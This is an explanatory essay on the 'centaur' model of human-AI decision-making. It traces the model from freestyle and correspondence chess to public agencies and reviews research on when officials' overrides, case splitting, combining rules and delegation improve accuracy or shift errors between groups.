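# The Centaur Model: Whether Humans and AI Together Make Better Public Decisions

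## The centaur idea, from chess to public offices

In the centaur model, a human and a machine divide a decision according to their strengths, in the hope of doing better than either would alone. The name comes from the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth, and the idea spread from chess. Governments use a version of it when a program ranks tax returns for audit, or estimates whether a defendant will return for trial, and an official then decides. The program is meant to supply consistency and the lessons of thousands of past cases, while the official supplies judgment and some knowledge of the person concerned. Much of the confidence in the model came from chess, but results in chess cannot settle whether it works for public decisions such as whom to investigate, release, tax or pay.

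### Kasparov's experiment and the amateurs who won

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue. He thought computers were strong where humans were weak, and vice versa, so he wondered how the two would play as partners. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes trying this in León, Spain, in June 1998, when he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played each other, each with a PC at hand. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, the match had six games, with 60 minutes for each player. The players could use chess programs for analysis, and could consult a database of past games in the third and fourth games only. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, and he attributed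 the difference to the machine, which had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

The six games at León, often cited as the birth of the centaur, suggest that two unequal players can become evenly matched when both use a program. The match could not show whether a champion with a program beats the program alone, because neither program played without a human.

The "freestyle" tournaments came closer to such a test. Between 2005 and 2008 the website Playchess hosted eight of them, open to humans, programs and any mixture of the two. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire rated 1685 and 1398, won the first tournament in a field that included grandmasters rated about a thousand points higher. They had three ordinary computers, and in the final they beat a grandmaster who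 had a strong colleague and computers of his own.

ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) describes their method. They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, drawn from their own experience or from the agreement of several programs. Each man analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two programs, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They knew from long use how each program judged particular kinds of position. They had also prepared their openings heavily, and Stephen had tried the one from the decisive game in hundreds of earlier games. At move 23 of that game they made an override, a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. Almost every program ranked a quiet pawn move first, but the pair played a queen move because it got in the way of the only plan they thought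 their opponent had.

Kasparov concluded from the result that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The lesson appeals to people who run organisations because a good process is easier to acquire than exceptional talent, but it rests largely on one tournament and one winning team. Later work gives it some support. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found no correspondence between how well people played unaided and how well they played as centaurs.

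The claim that a human and a machine together beat a machine alone has a more mixed record than its reputation suggests. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that a centaur team consistently took first place in the freestyle events. But the team that won the second tournament was "driven by the program Hydra", a special-purpose chess machine, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006). In June 2007, ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* reported that a 32-processor computer playing on its own had come first in the qualifying stage of the sixth event. The same computer finished sixth in the final, behind a husband and wife working with programs, according to Nickel (2007) in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Humans with machines were often ahead in those years, but narrowly enough that one poor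 performance could cost them the lead.

### Whether a person still helps a chess program

Chess programs have improved enormously since 2008. The closest surviving format to freestyle is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs. As late as 2016, its new world champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, told an interviewer that success came from feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did. The Washington Times (2016) quoted him and reported that 87 percent of the games in that final had ended in draws.

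Jon Edwards won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) gives an example of what a human could once contribute. In a 2017 game against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he played a new twelfth move that programs had passed over because at shallow depth it appears to lose a piece. Before the game began, he had found the continuation, several moves further on, that shows it does not. Edwards thinks programs built on neural networks have closed most of this gap. He sees slow manoeuvring behind fixed pawns as the main hope left for humans. He tried it in the final, spent 37 moves getting his opponent to advance one pawn, and drew.

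In that championship, 119 of 136 games were draws, about the same share as in 2016. But the overall share obscures a change, because one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without him, 116 of 120 games were draws, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on the Chess.com forum. In the next final, Tani (2025) records in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, there were 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 because one competitor died, and ten players share the title.

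This is strong evidence that differences between the humans no longer affect the teams' results. It is weaker evidence that the humans add nothing, because nobody entered a program alone for comparison, and if sound play by both sides leads to a draw, even a brilliant idea may not produce a win. Anicker (2025) goes further in *When machines take over*, a sociologist's study of professional chess, stating that by 2017 human intervention could only make chess computers play worse, though this claim is part of a historical account and was not measured. The pseudonymous essayist gwern reckons that the centaur era in chess lasted barely a decade. For practical purposes that seems right, since a person today adds little or nothing to a top program, except possibly for rare ideas in very slow games.

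This changes the analogy but doesn't make it useless. Centaurs had an advantage in chess while the human and the program were close enough in strength, and made different enough mistakes, for each to catch some of the other's. An agency that cites the amateurs of 2005 would need to show that the same is true of its own officials and program today.

Shoresh and Loewenstein tested how much the relation matters, using programs in both roles. Maia, which learned from human games and picks the moves a strong club player would, stood in for the human. Its partner was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" picked between them. Over 1,000 games against a third program, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and a Leela of similar strength 0.35. With an expert chess program as manager, the team reached 0.48, and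 at most 0.50 when the expert searched more deeply. The team reached 0.54 with a manager that had only learned from results which partner to trust in which position, without access to the proposed moves. It reached 0.80 with an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game against the actual opponent.

Extra expertise helped so little because the expert rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the weaker partners had to carry on. The team beat both its members but fell far short of its manager, since the expert at its strongest would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves. The gain also shrank as the experimenters made Leela stronger. At the first step up, both managers still beat Leela alone, but at the two larger gaps neither did. The oracle still found plenty to gain there, in a small number of decisions where the weaker partner's move mattered a great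 deal, but no realistic manager could tell which decisions those were. No real people took part, so the results show how the mechanism works but not how human staff would perform.

### Two claims that sound alike

"Humans and AI work better together" can mean two things. Augmentation means that the human with AI does better than the human alone. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the human with AI does better than either alone. The centaur model is supposed to achieve complementarity, but much of the evidence cited for it shows only augmentation.

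Suppose an official working alone decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, a program alone decides 80 correctly, and the official with the program's advice decides 76 correctly. The advice helps the official get six more cases right, but the program alone would have got four more right than the two together. This can happen if each case needs a yes or a no and the official overrides the program 16 times, correcting 6 mistakes and replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones (80 + 6 − 10 = 76). An agency that compares its results before and after buying the program will see a rise from 70 to 76 and call it a success. Unless someone also scores the program by itself, the agency won't learn that the program alone would have decided 80 correctly. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

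Officials can make two opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. Algorithm aversion means giving the advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, which leads officials to override it when they should not. Automation bias means following the advice even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, so officials miss overrides they should have made. Telling staff to trust the program more will tend to reduce algorithm aversion but increase automation bias.

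### Ways of dividing a decision

Much depends on how the human and the machine divide the work. Kasparov envisioned the machine calculating tactics and the human planning strategy. A benefits office divides work in the same way when a program extracts income figures from a claimant's documents and an officer judges whether two people at one address form a household. When each does a separate part, much of the danger arises when work passes from one to the other.

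In case splitting, the machine decides some cases and a human decides the rest. A tax agency might let a program clear simple returns and send unusual ones to an inspector. The inspector's skill then matters only for the cases that reach her, so the sorting rule is as important as either partner. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager was such a rule, since its input included the chess position but not the proposed moves.

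Public offices that use a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of some outcome, typically follow the advice design, in which the AI gives a score or recommendation on each case and a human makes the final decision. This design keeps a named person responsible, but it also lets that person alone decide how much weight to give the advice, which led to the 10 bad overrides in the example above.

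An ensemble removes that discretion. The official and the program judge the same case independently, and a fixed rule, such as averaging their estimates, combines their answers. The official cannot defer to the program because she has not seen its answer. But even if she knows a fact that decides the case, the rule gives her estimate only its usual weight.

Some researchers define a centaur more narrowly than any of these. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use the word for hybrid models that "combine both formal analytics and human intuition in a symbiotic manner". They contrast this with a human in the loop, a person who must take part in, or can change, each decision before it takes effect. They compare having a human in the loop to a business partnership and a centaur to a merger, because human intuition goes into the training of the centaur model itself. They report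 that in work with the Mayo Clinic on patients after transplants, a model of this kind did best, followed by the plain algorithm and then the human experts. That is complementarity, although the result comes from Saghafian's own laboratory, and a hospital can measure outcomes by counting readmissions. An office that buys a finished program and shows its score to an official has a human in the loop, so it is a centaur only in the wider sense.

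### How public decisions differ from chess

Unlike a chess player, an official may have private information, meaning facts about a case that the official can see and the algorithm cannot. Kasparov called chess a "100 percent information game": both players, and any program, see the whole board. But a caseworker on a doorstep may notice a frightened child or a new bruise that appears in no database. People may therefore have a role in public decisions even when the program is more accurate on average.

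Most of the other differences make it harder for a human and an AI to do better together, or at least harder to check whether they do. Everyone accepts the result of a chess game, but a decision to take a child from its parents involves weighing the risk of abuse against the harm of separation, and two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which error is worse. Anyone who claims that the pair "does better" must say at what, because greater accuracy may come with higher costs or with more mistakes about one group of people than another.

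Results also arrive late, or never. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody will learn whether he would have come back for trial. This hurts both partners. The program learns from records that contain outcomes only for the people whom earlier officials released, investigated or audited. Saghafian and Idan, drawing on the psychologists Hogarth, Kahneman and Klein, hold that intuition deserves trust only after long experience in a stable setting with reliable feedback, and a bail judge gets little such feedback. Shoresh and Loewenstein's manager learned whom to trust by playing out both moves from the same position, but a court cannot both release and detain the same defendant to compare the results.

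A public office also has to answer for how it reaches a decision. When some people suspected the amateurs of 2005 of having secret help, Kasparov joked that even the devil's assistance would have been within the rules, because only the moves counted. An official, however, has to treat like cases alike and give reasons. If two claimants with the same facts get different answers because one officer overrides the program and another does not, the second claimant has a grievance however accurate the office is on average. The law may also require a human to review certain decisions. In those cases, the agency can still learn from comparing its results with those of the machine alone, but it may not be free to let the machine decide by itself.

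Finally, people cannot choose which public office decides their case. Cramton and Stephen could drop a program that misjudged their positions, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis can often ask another doctor. If a benefits office wrongly stops someone's payments, she can appeal, but she cannot take her claim to a competitor, so the office loses no customers by its mistake.

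## When a person and an algorithm together can beat the better of the two

An official and a program can together beat the better of the two only if each gets right some cases that the other gets wrong. The usual reason to expect this is that they work from different information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, describes the difference with a simple model. The program predicts an outcome, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, from recorded facts X (age, charges and criminal history). The judge knows X and also has private information U, such as a gang tattoo or signs of remorse. Irrelevant cues ε, such as her tiredness or the defendant's manner, affect her too. The program's prediction is therefore f(X), and the judge's is g(X, U, ε).

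An official can improve decisions by using private information (U) or by making better use of the recorded facts (X) than the program does. She can make them worse by responding to noise (ε) or by weighing the same recorded facts differently from one day to the next. She can't simply decide to use U and ignore ε, because the two are hard to tell apart in a courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count remorse as private information and demeanour as noise, but a judge mostly learns of a defendant's remorse from his demeanour.

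### When an override helps

Suppose an office uses the advice design, and each case needs a yes or a no. Whenever the official follows the program, the pair and the program give the same answer, so any difference in accuracy must come from her overrides. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one:

accuracy of the pair = accuracy of the program + (useful overrides − harmful overrides) ÷ all cases

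The pair therefore beats the program when more than half of the overrides correct the program's mistakes. The official who overrode 16 recommendations did worse than the program because only 6 of those overrides were right. How often judges override the program does not show whether they improve on it.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call the condition "Human Correction". They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for complementarity when the program is more accurate than the person on average and the person never rejects an answer that she and the program both reached. This is because a pair that beats the program must also beat the person, who is less accurate. If the person is more accurate than the program, the condition is instead that her own answer was wrong in more than half of the cases where she drops it for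 the program's.

They then looked at seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer (simulated in most of the studies) and made a final decision. Doctor and AI together did better than either alone in three of the seven. The override counts fit the rule closely. In those three sets, between 59 and 83 percent of the AI answers that doctors overrode were wrong, compared with between 39 and 49 percent in the other four. The AI was slightly less accurate than the unaided doctors in each of the three sets and more accurate in each of the other four.

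Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the same counts look more like algorithm aversion than deference. In the four failures, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their own answer about 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they were still correcting it in most cases. The problem was that doctors who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their own answer, in 59 to 84 percent of cases.

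The threshold of one half holds only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Let G be the cost of wrongly granting a claim and R the cost of wrongly refusing one. If the program recommends refusal and has a chance q of being wrong, granting the claim anyway saves qR on average and costs (1 − q)G. The override is worth making when

q > G ÷ (G + R)

Suppose a benefits office counts a wrongful payment as one unit of harm and a wrongful refusal as four. An official should then overturn a refusal if the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in five, but overturn a grant only if that chance exceeds four in five. If officials grant 100 claims that the program would have refused, and are right about 30, they add 40 errors but reduce harm by 50 units (30 × 4 − 70). If they refuse 100 claims that the program would have granted, and are right about 70, they remove 40 errors but increase harm by 50 units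 (30 × 4 − 70). The office therefore has to score overturned refusals and overturned grants separately.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, apply the same logic to deciding whether to back a project. If a success is worth 1, the decision-maker should go ahead when the probability of success exceeds the cost. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that data cannot settle what level of risk should count as "high". An agency that leaves a program's cut-off at 50 percent has in effect decided that the two mistakes are equally bad, perhaps without anyone discussing it.

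### Ten thousand claims

A hypothetical example shows how these quantities interact. An agency has 10,000 claims to decide, and its program gives high-confidence answers on 7,000 and low-confidence answers on the other 3,000. Officials need 20 minutes for each claim they examine.

| Arrangement | Right on the 7,000 sure claims | Right on the 3,000 unsure claims | Right overall | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
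| Program alone | 94% | 64% | 85.0% | 0 |
| Officials alone | 82% | 76% | 80.2% | 3,333 |
| Case splitting | 94% | 76% | 88.6% | 1,000 |
| Case splitting, plus 700 overrides of sure claims | 87% | 76% | 83.7% | 3,333 |

The program is better overall, but the officials are better on the claims that are hard for it. Case splitting gives the officials those claims and leaves the rest to the program. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who have tested this approach experimentally, call it selective automation. It yields 360 more correct decisions than the program alone and takes 1,000 staff hours, or a little under three hours for each additional correct decision.

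Now suppose the agency also lets officials review the sure claims, and they override 700 of them. They correct 105 mistakes by the program but reverse 595 correct decisions. This net loss of 490 lowers the total to 83.7 percent, below the program alone. The officials have to look through all 7,000 claims to choose the 700, so the agency also pays for 2,333 more hours of work.

These officials' overrides correct a mistake 15 percent of the time. Random overrides would do so 6 percent of the time, because that is how often the program is wrong on the sure claims. The officials therefore know something useful, but not enough to justify overturning answers that are right 94 percent of the time. At that rate, about 514 overrides would cancel the benefit of case splitting. Even if every override turned a refusal into a grant, and a wrongful refusal were four times as bad as a wrongful payment,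 20 percent of overrides would have to be correct for them to do as much good as harm.

The best arrangement also changes when the program improves. Suppose a new version gets 80 percent of the unsure claims right instead of 64. The program alone is now right on 89.8 percent of all claims. Case splitting stays at 88.6 percent, because officials still decide the unsure claims and get 76 percent of them right. The agency would spend 1,000 hours on case splitting and get 120 more claims wrong than if it used the program alone. An agency that tested its arrangement once and then updated the software might not notice this, because the officials perform as they did before.

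Officials might still improve accuracy if the unsure claims were split further. Perhaps a home visit provides the answer in 600 of the 3,000 unsure claims, and officials are right on 96 percent of those and 71 percent of the other 2,400. Their average is still 76 percent. If the new program is right on 80 percent of both groups, sending only the 600 to officials would raise overall accuracy to 90.8 percent and take 200 hours. But the rule that sorts claims can use only the recorded facts, which may look the same for both groups.

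Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that this limit is general. A sorting rule makes the best possible assignments only if it can identify exactly the cases where the person is the better judge. When the person relies on information outside the records, the rule can only use her average success among cases with the same record. Its assignments are then the best possible only if, within every such set of cases, her private information never changes which partner is more likely to be right. An automatic sorting rule is therefore less able to identify when to call on an official if more of her value comes from information only she has.

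### Why no rule for combining answers is safe in advance

An agency could instead use an ensemble, in which the person and the algorithm each estimate the probability that a claim is valid. Suppose both are calibrated, meaning that of the claims each gives an 80 percent chance, 80 percent are valid. It seems that a sensible rule for combining their estimates, such as averaging them or trusting the more confident partner, should then do no worse than the weaker partner.

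Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or a no. They prove that unless such a rule essentially always follows the same party, it will in some situations be less accurate than every party it draws on.

In a small example of this, built by the method of their proof, an office has 34 claims and grants a claim when the average of the two estimates is above 50 percent.

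| Claims | Truth | Official's estimate | Program's estimate | Average | Result of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | invalid | 40% | 80% | 60% | wrongly granted |
| 2 | valid | 40% | 100% | 70% | rightly granted |
| 12 | valid | 100% | 80% | 90% | rightly granted |
| 3 | invalid | 80% | 40% | 60% | wrongly granted |
| 2 | valid | 100% | 40% | 70% | rightly granted |
| 12 | valid | 80% | 100% | 90% | rightly granted |

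Both partners are calibrated. The official gives five claims a 40 percent chance of being valid, and two of them are; she gives fifteen claims an 80 percent chance, and twelve are valid. The same is true of the program. Working alone, each would wrongly refuse two claims and wrongly grant three, making five errors. Averaging their estimates produces six errors, and so does trusting the more confident partner.

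Calibration describes how often an estimate of 80 percent is right overall, but not how often the official's 80 percent is right when the program's estimate is 40 percent, which in this case is never. If the office had recorded both estimates and the outcomes, it could have learned to refuse all six claims with that combination, and would have made no errors. But it could not safely have adopted that rule before seeing the record, since in another office the same combination might usually mean a valid claim.

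The theorem has one exception. When a calibrated party is completely certain, its answer is right whatever the other party knows. One partner can therefore decide every case, with the other overruling it only when certain. If the official decides the 34 claims and the program overrules her only when its estimate is 0 or 100 percent, the two claims she would have wrongly refused are approved. The errors fall from five to three, fewer than either partner makes alone.

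The roles can also be reversed, with a program deciding and an official correcting only its obvious mistakes. She might recognise that a debt in the file belongs to another person with the same name. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken legs", because a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema will be wrong if he has broken his leg. The guarantee holds only if the official is certain, and even 95 percent certainty is not enough. No official is infallible, so in practice an agency would have to check whether the "obvious" mistakes were in fact mistakes.

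The theorem is about guarantees and does not mean that combined judgments usually fail. It also assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong. If an office instead scores estimates by their squared distance from the outcome, averaging never does worse than the weaker partner. Peng and colleagues note that other methods of combining predictions work either because the partners' judgments are independent of each other or because someone has learned from past outcomes how they behave together.

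### When both partners use the same evidence

A second opinion can be very valuable when it rests on independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of true cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one flag is available, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5 percent, too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1 percent. The same arithmetic would apply to a rare kind of fraud, where an inspector and a program might each be nearly useless alone.

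However, officials and programs often use the same file. Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They model someone who treats the AI's answer as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect. A caseworker makes this mistake when she reads about three missed appointments, sees a high risk score that reflects those appointments, and takes the score as confirmation.

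In the model, the result of pairing a person with an AI depends on the overlap and on the AI's precision, a measure of how closely its signal tracks the truth. In one case, the person's own evidence is exactly as precise as what everyone knew beforehand. With an overlap of 67 percent, a weak AI makes the person's judgment worse. The pair becomes the best option when the AI's precision reaches about 0.68 times the person's, but once it passes about 1.10 times, the AI does better alone. With an overlap of 45 percent, the pair does better than either partner alone for any AI up to about 1.55 times the person's precision. Above 75 percent overlap, the pair is never the best option at any level of AI precision, and the better partner should work alone.

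A perfectly rational person in the same model always gains from the AI, because she counts only the part of its evidence that is new to her. Training people to do the same could therefore, in principle, widen the range in which the pair does best. The model also suggests that an hour on a home visit may be more useful than an hour rereading the file, even if the visit is less informative by itself, because the AI has already used the file.

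Byun and Wilder reach a related result for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is. She is sure to gain from it if its errors are unrelated to hers or tend to run opposite to them, as long as its predictions have at least some known minimum link to the truth. If the two tend to err together, the guarantee holds only if the AI is accurate enough, or her own judgment poor enough, to make up for it. When Byun and Wilder compared human predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science questions, the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to concentrate on what others might miss reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. The comparison did not involve officials judging cases, but a program trained on officials' past decisions may well share their mistakes.

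### Why people hand over the wrong cases

An official could use private information that a sorting rule may lack to choose which cases to hand to a program, but she cannot see everything that makes a case easy or hard for it. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person who must treat cases the same way if they look the same to her. She hands over a whole category of such cases if the program's average error in it is lower than her own, and the program then acts without her review.

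The main example has 16 equally likely cases arranged in a grid, each with a number as its correct answer, such as the right payment amount. The person can identify a case's row, and the program can identify its column.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Person's average squared error | Program's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 |
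| 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 |

The person does best by answering with the average of the row, and the program alone does best by answering with the average of the column. She keeps row 3 and hands the other rows to the program. The average error is then 54.5, compared with 204 if she decides everything and 202 if the program does. But she should also have kept the cases in column 1 of rows 1, 2 and 4, where her answer of 12 would have been closer than the program's 14. She can't pick these three cases out because all four cases in a row look the same to her.

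A different program would help more. The 40 in row 3 raises the program's averages even though it never handles that row. If its designer leaves row 3 out of the calculation, the pair's error falls from 54.5 to 5.3, but the program's error when working alone rises from 202 to about 268. An agency that tested each program alone would therefore buy the one that works less well with a person. Greenwood and colleagues also show that a program designed for people to use as often as possible can work less well with them than one that leaves them more of the work, which matters if a supplier earns money from each use.

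A person who delegates in this way never does worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This result assumes that she knows how large her own errors and the program's are in every category, so it does not contradict Peng and colleagues. Greenwood and colleagues suggest that she might learn this from experience or from other users. A shopper whose software overpays for a flight may soon find out, but a bail judge gets so little feedback that she may delegate or keep the wrong category for years. Even a judge who knew the average errors might keep too many cases because she preferred to stay in control.

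### Who should have the final say

So far the official's skill has been the same under every arrangement. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) let it depend on how hard she works, and ask whether she or the program should have the final say. In their model, an organisation wants to choose the best of several projects. The program finds the organisation's favourite with probability E. The employee can learn which projects are good by making an effort, but her preferences may differ slightly from the organisation's.

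If the employee has the final say, she chooses her own favourite whenever she finds it, and otherwise follows the program. If the program has the final say, her work matters only when the program finds nothing, so she has less reason to work and may "fall asleep at the wheel". Even when she has the final say, she works less hard if she likes what the program would choose, because she loses little by not looking.

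As an example of the model with invented numbers, suppose an inspector must choose a site to visit. Her favourite site is worth 90 to the agency, and a program's choice is worth 100. Without a program, she works hard enough to find her site 80 percent of the time, which gives the agency an average of 72. The agency then buys a program that finds the best site half the time. The inspector values its choice half as much as her own, and each extra bit of effort gets steadily harder for her.

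If the program has the final say, her chance of finding her site falls to 40 percent and the agency gets 68 (50 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 90), so buying a useful program has left it worse off. If the inspector keeps the final say, her chance falls only to 60 percent and the agency gets 74 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50). With a program that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the agency does slightly better by letting the program decide (90.7) than by letting the inspector decide (90.0). But a program that succeeds only 30 percent of the time would leave the agency with less than 72 even if the inspector kept the final say.

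The general rule compares what the program's authority gains with what it costs in effort. Let α be the value of the employee's favourite project as a share of the organisation's favourite, here 0.9. If E is at least α, the program should decide. If E is lower, the program should decide only if

(1 − E) ÷ (1 − E/α) ≥ her effort with the final say ÷ her effort without it

For the program that succeeds half the time, the left side is 1.125 and the right side is 1.5, so the inspector should decide. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Athey told Miller (2020) that an organisation might leave people in charge even when the AI decides better, "because that motivates them to pay attention".

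The model also implies that if people relax too much when the program is good, an organisation may gain by using a worse one. Athey and colleagues describe an "unreliable" AI, which has the final say but fails often enough to keep people working, and an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that she makes the effort to decide before it does. A firm that does this mostly risks its own money, but a benefits office would be risking the income of claimants who never agreed to take that risk. The office would also struggle to defend a program it had made worse on purpose.

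Paying people for correct decisions becomes a more expensive way to keep them attentive as the program improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers workers who can submit an AI's answer without checking it. If their pay depends only on the accuracy their employer observes, the cost of getting them to make any real effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose an official is paid a bonus for each correct decision, and careful checking raises her accuracy from 80 to 90 percent. By checking, she earns the bonus in 10 more cases out of 100. If the same checking raises accuracy only from 99 to 99.5 percent, she earns it in one more case out of 200, so the bonus has to be 20 times as large to have the same effect. Agencies that never learn which decisions were correct cannot pay such a bonus, but they can still choose who has the final say and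 how many cases each official must check in a day.

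## How combining people and algorithms changes who bears the errors

A human and an algorithm together can make fewer mistakes overall than either would alone, yet make more mistakes about one group of people. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Group B might be recent immigrants, whose short records give the algorithm little information.

| Arrangement | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Overall error rate | Errors about B |
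|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 400 |
| Algorithm alone | 10% | 30% | 14% | 600 |
| Officials with the algorithm | 10% | 22% | 12.4% | 440 |

The pair achieves complementarity, making 760 fewer errors than officials alone and 160 fewer than the algorithm alone. But compared with officials alone, group A gets all of the improvement, and group B has 40 more errors. Error disparity, the difference in error rates between groups, rises from zero to 12 percentage points.

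Testing the officials and the algorithm separately would not have revealed the pair's disparity, because it depends on when officials follow the algorithm. Alone, the officials show no disparity and the algorithm shows one of 20 points. Whether the pair is an improvement also depends on what it replaces. If the algorithm had been deciding alone, bringing in officials would have cut errors in group B from 30 to 22 percent.

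Who bears the 40 extra errors also depends on their type. If they are wrongful refusals, people in group B bear them. If they are wrongful payments, taxpayers do, at least until the agency asks for the money back.

### Whether every group can gain

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, ask whether a pair can beat both partners while making every group better off than under humans alone. They divide cases into types. For each type, let h be the human's error rate, a the algorithm's, and w the weight that the human's own judgment carries in the final decision. The pair's error rate is then

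c = (1 − w)a + wh

In the example, w is 0 in group A and 0.8 in group B (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22). The formula assumes that, within each type of case, the pair does no better than the better partner and no worse than the weaker one.

The pair can therefore improve on the human in every type only if the algorithm is better than the human in every type. But then the algorithm alone would do at least as well as the pair, so there would be no complementarity. According to the paper's introduction, with complementarity at least one group does worse than under humans alone, but the proof supports only the weaker conclusion that at least one group fails to gain. For example, if officials had ignored the algorithm for everyone in group B, that group's error rate would have stayed at 20 percent and the overall rate would have been 12 percent.

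These types can be much narrower than the groups that discrimination law protects. In a plain-language summary of the paper, Donahue (2022) gives the example of diabetic women in their late twenties whose scans came from one machine. Suppose the algorithm errs in 10 percent of one half of group B's cases and 50 percent of the other half. Officials who followed it in the first half and ignored it in the second would err in 15 percent of group B's cases, so the group as a whole would gain. An official with private information might also do better with the algorithm than either could alone on the same type of case, a possibility the model excludes.

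Complementarity is easier to achieve when error rates vary a lot between types of case, but this variation does not always produce an unequal result. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor grading the severity of a disease is off by 1.15 grades on one type of patient and 0.35 on another, while the algorithm is off by 0.2 and 0.8. Together they are off by 0.44 and 0.46, so the disparity almost disappears, although the second type of patient was better off with the doctor alone. In another example, with three types of patient, the disparity is 0.80 for the doctor, 0.83 for the algorithm and about 0.84 for the two together.

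Donahue and colleagues give a condition that prevents this last result. The pair's disparity cannot exceed the larger of the partners' separate disparities if one partner is at least as good as the other on the type of case where the pair does best, and the other partner is at least as good on the type where the pair does worst. The agency's example meets this condition, since the algorithm is better in group A and the officials are better in group B. But the condition only guarantees a disparity of no more than 20 points, the algorithm's own figure, and does not protect group B from a rise from zero to 12.

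### Overrides that favour one group

Officials can also create a disparity even when the algorithm treats two groups identically. Suppose it recommends refusing 200 claims out of 1,000 in each group. Officials overturn 30 percent of those refusals in the first group and 10 percent in the second. The first group ends up with 140 refusals and the second with 180, a gap of 4 percentage points that an audit of the software would not detect.

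Whether the gap is unfair depends on which refusals should have been overturned. If 60 in the first group and 20 in the second were mistakes, and officials overturned exactly those, they corrected the errors of an algorithm that only appeared to treat the groups equally. If each group had 60 mistaken refusals, at least 40 people in the second group lost claims they should have won. The agency can tell these situations apart only by checking a sample of refusals in both groups, including those that officials left in place.

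Overrides can also narrow a gap. In child protection, researchers have reported that workers' decisions reduced a racial disparity in an algorithm's recommendations.

A second assessment can shift outcomes between groups, as an override can. In 2020 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began ranking homeless people for housing services with a score based on county records. When a person's records are sparse, staff also give them a survey and use the higher of the two scores, so the survey can raise their priority but never lower it. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* that, among single adults, staff gave the survey to 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients.

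When the automated score set their priority, Black and white clients enrolled with housing providers at similar rates. But overall, 23.3 percent of white clients enrolled, compared with 19.5 percent of Black clients, a gap about as large as under the previous system. White clients had less complete records and more often met criteria such as chronic homelessness, so staff could have produced much of this gap by following the rules. The study covered only 399 surveys, and after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for eligibility, the racial difference among surveyed clients was no longer statistically significant.

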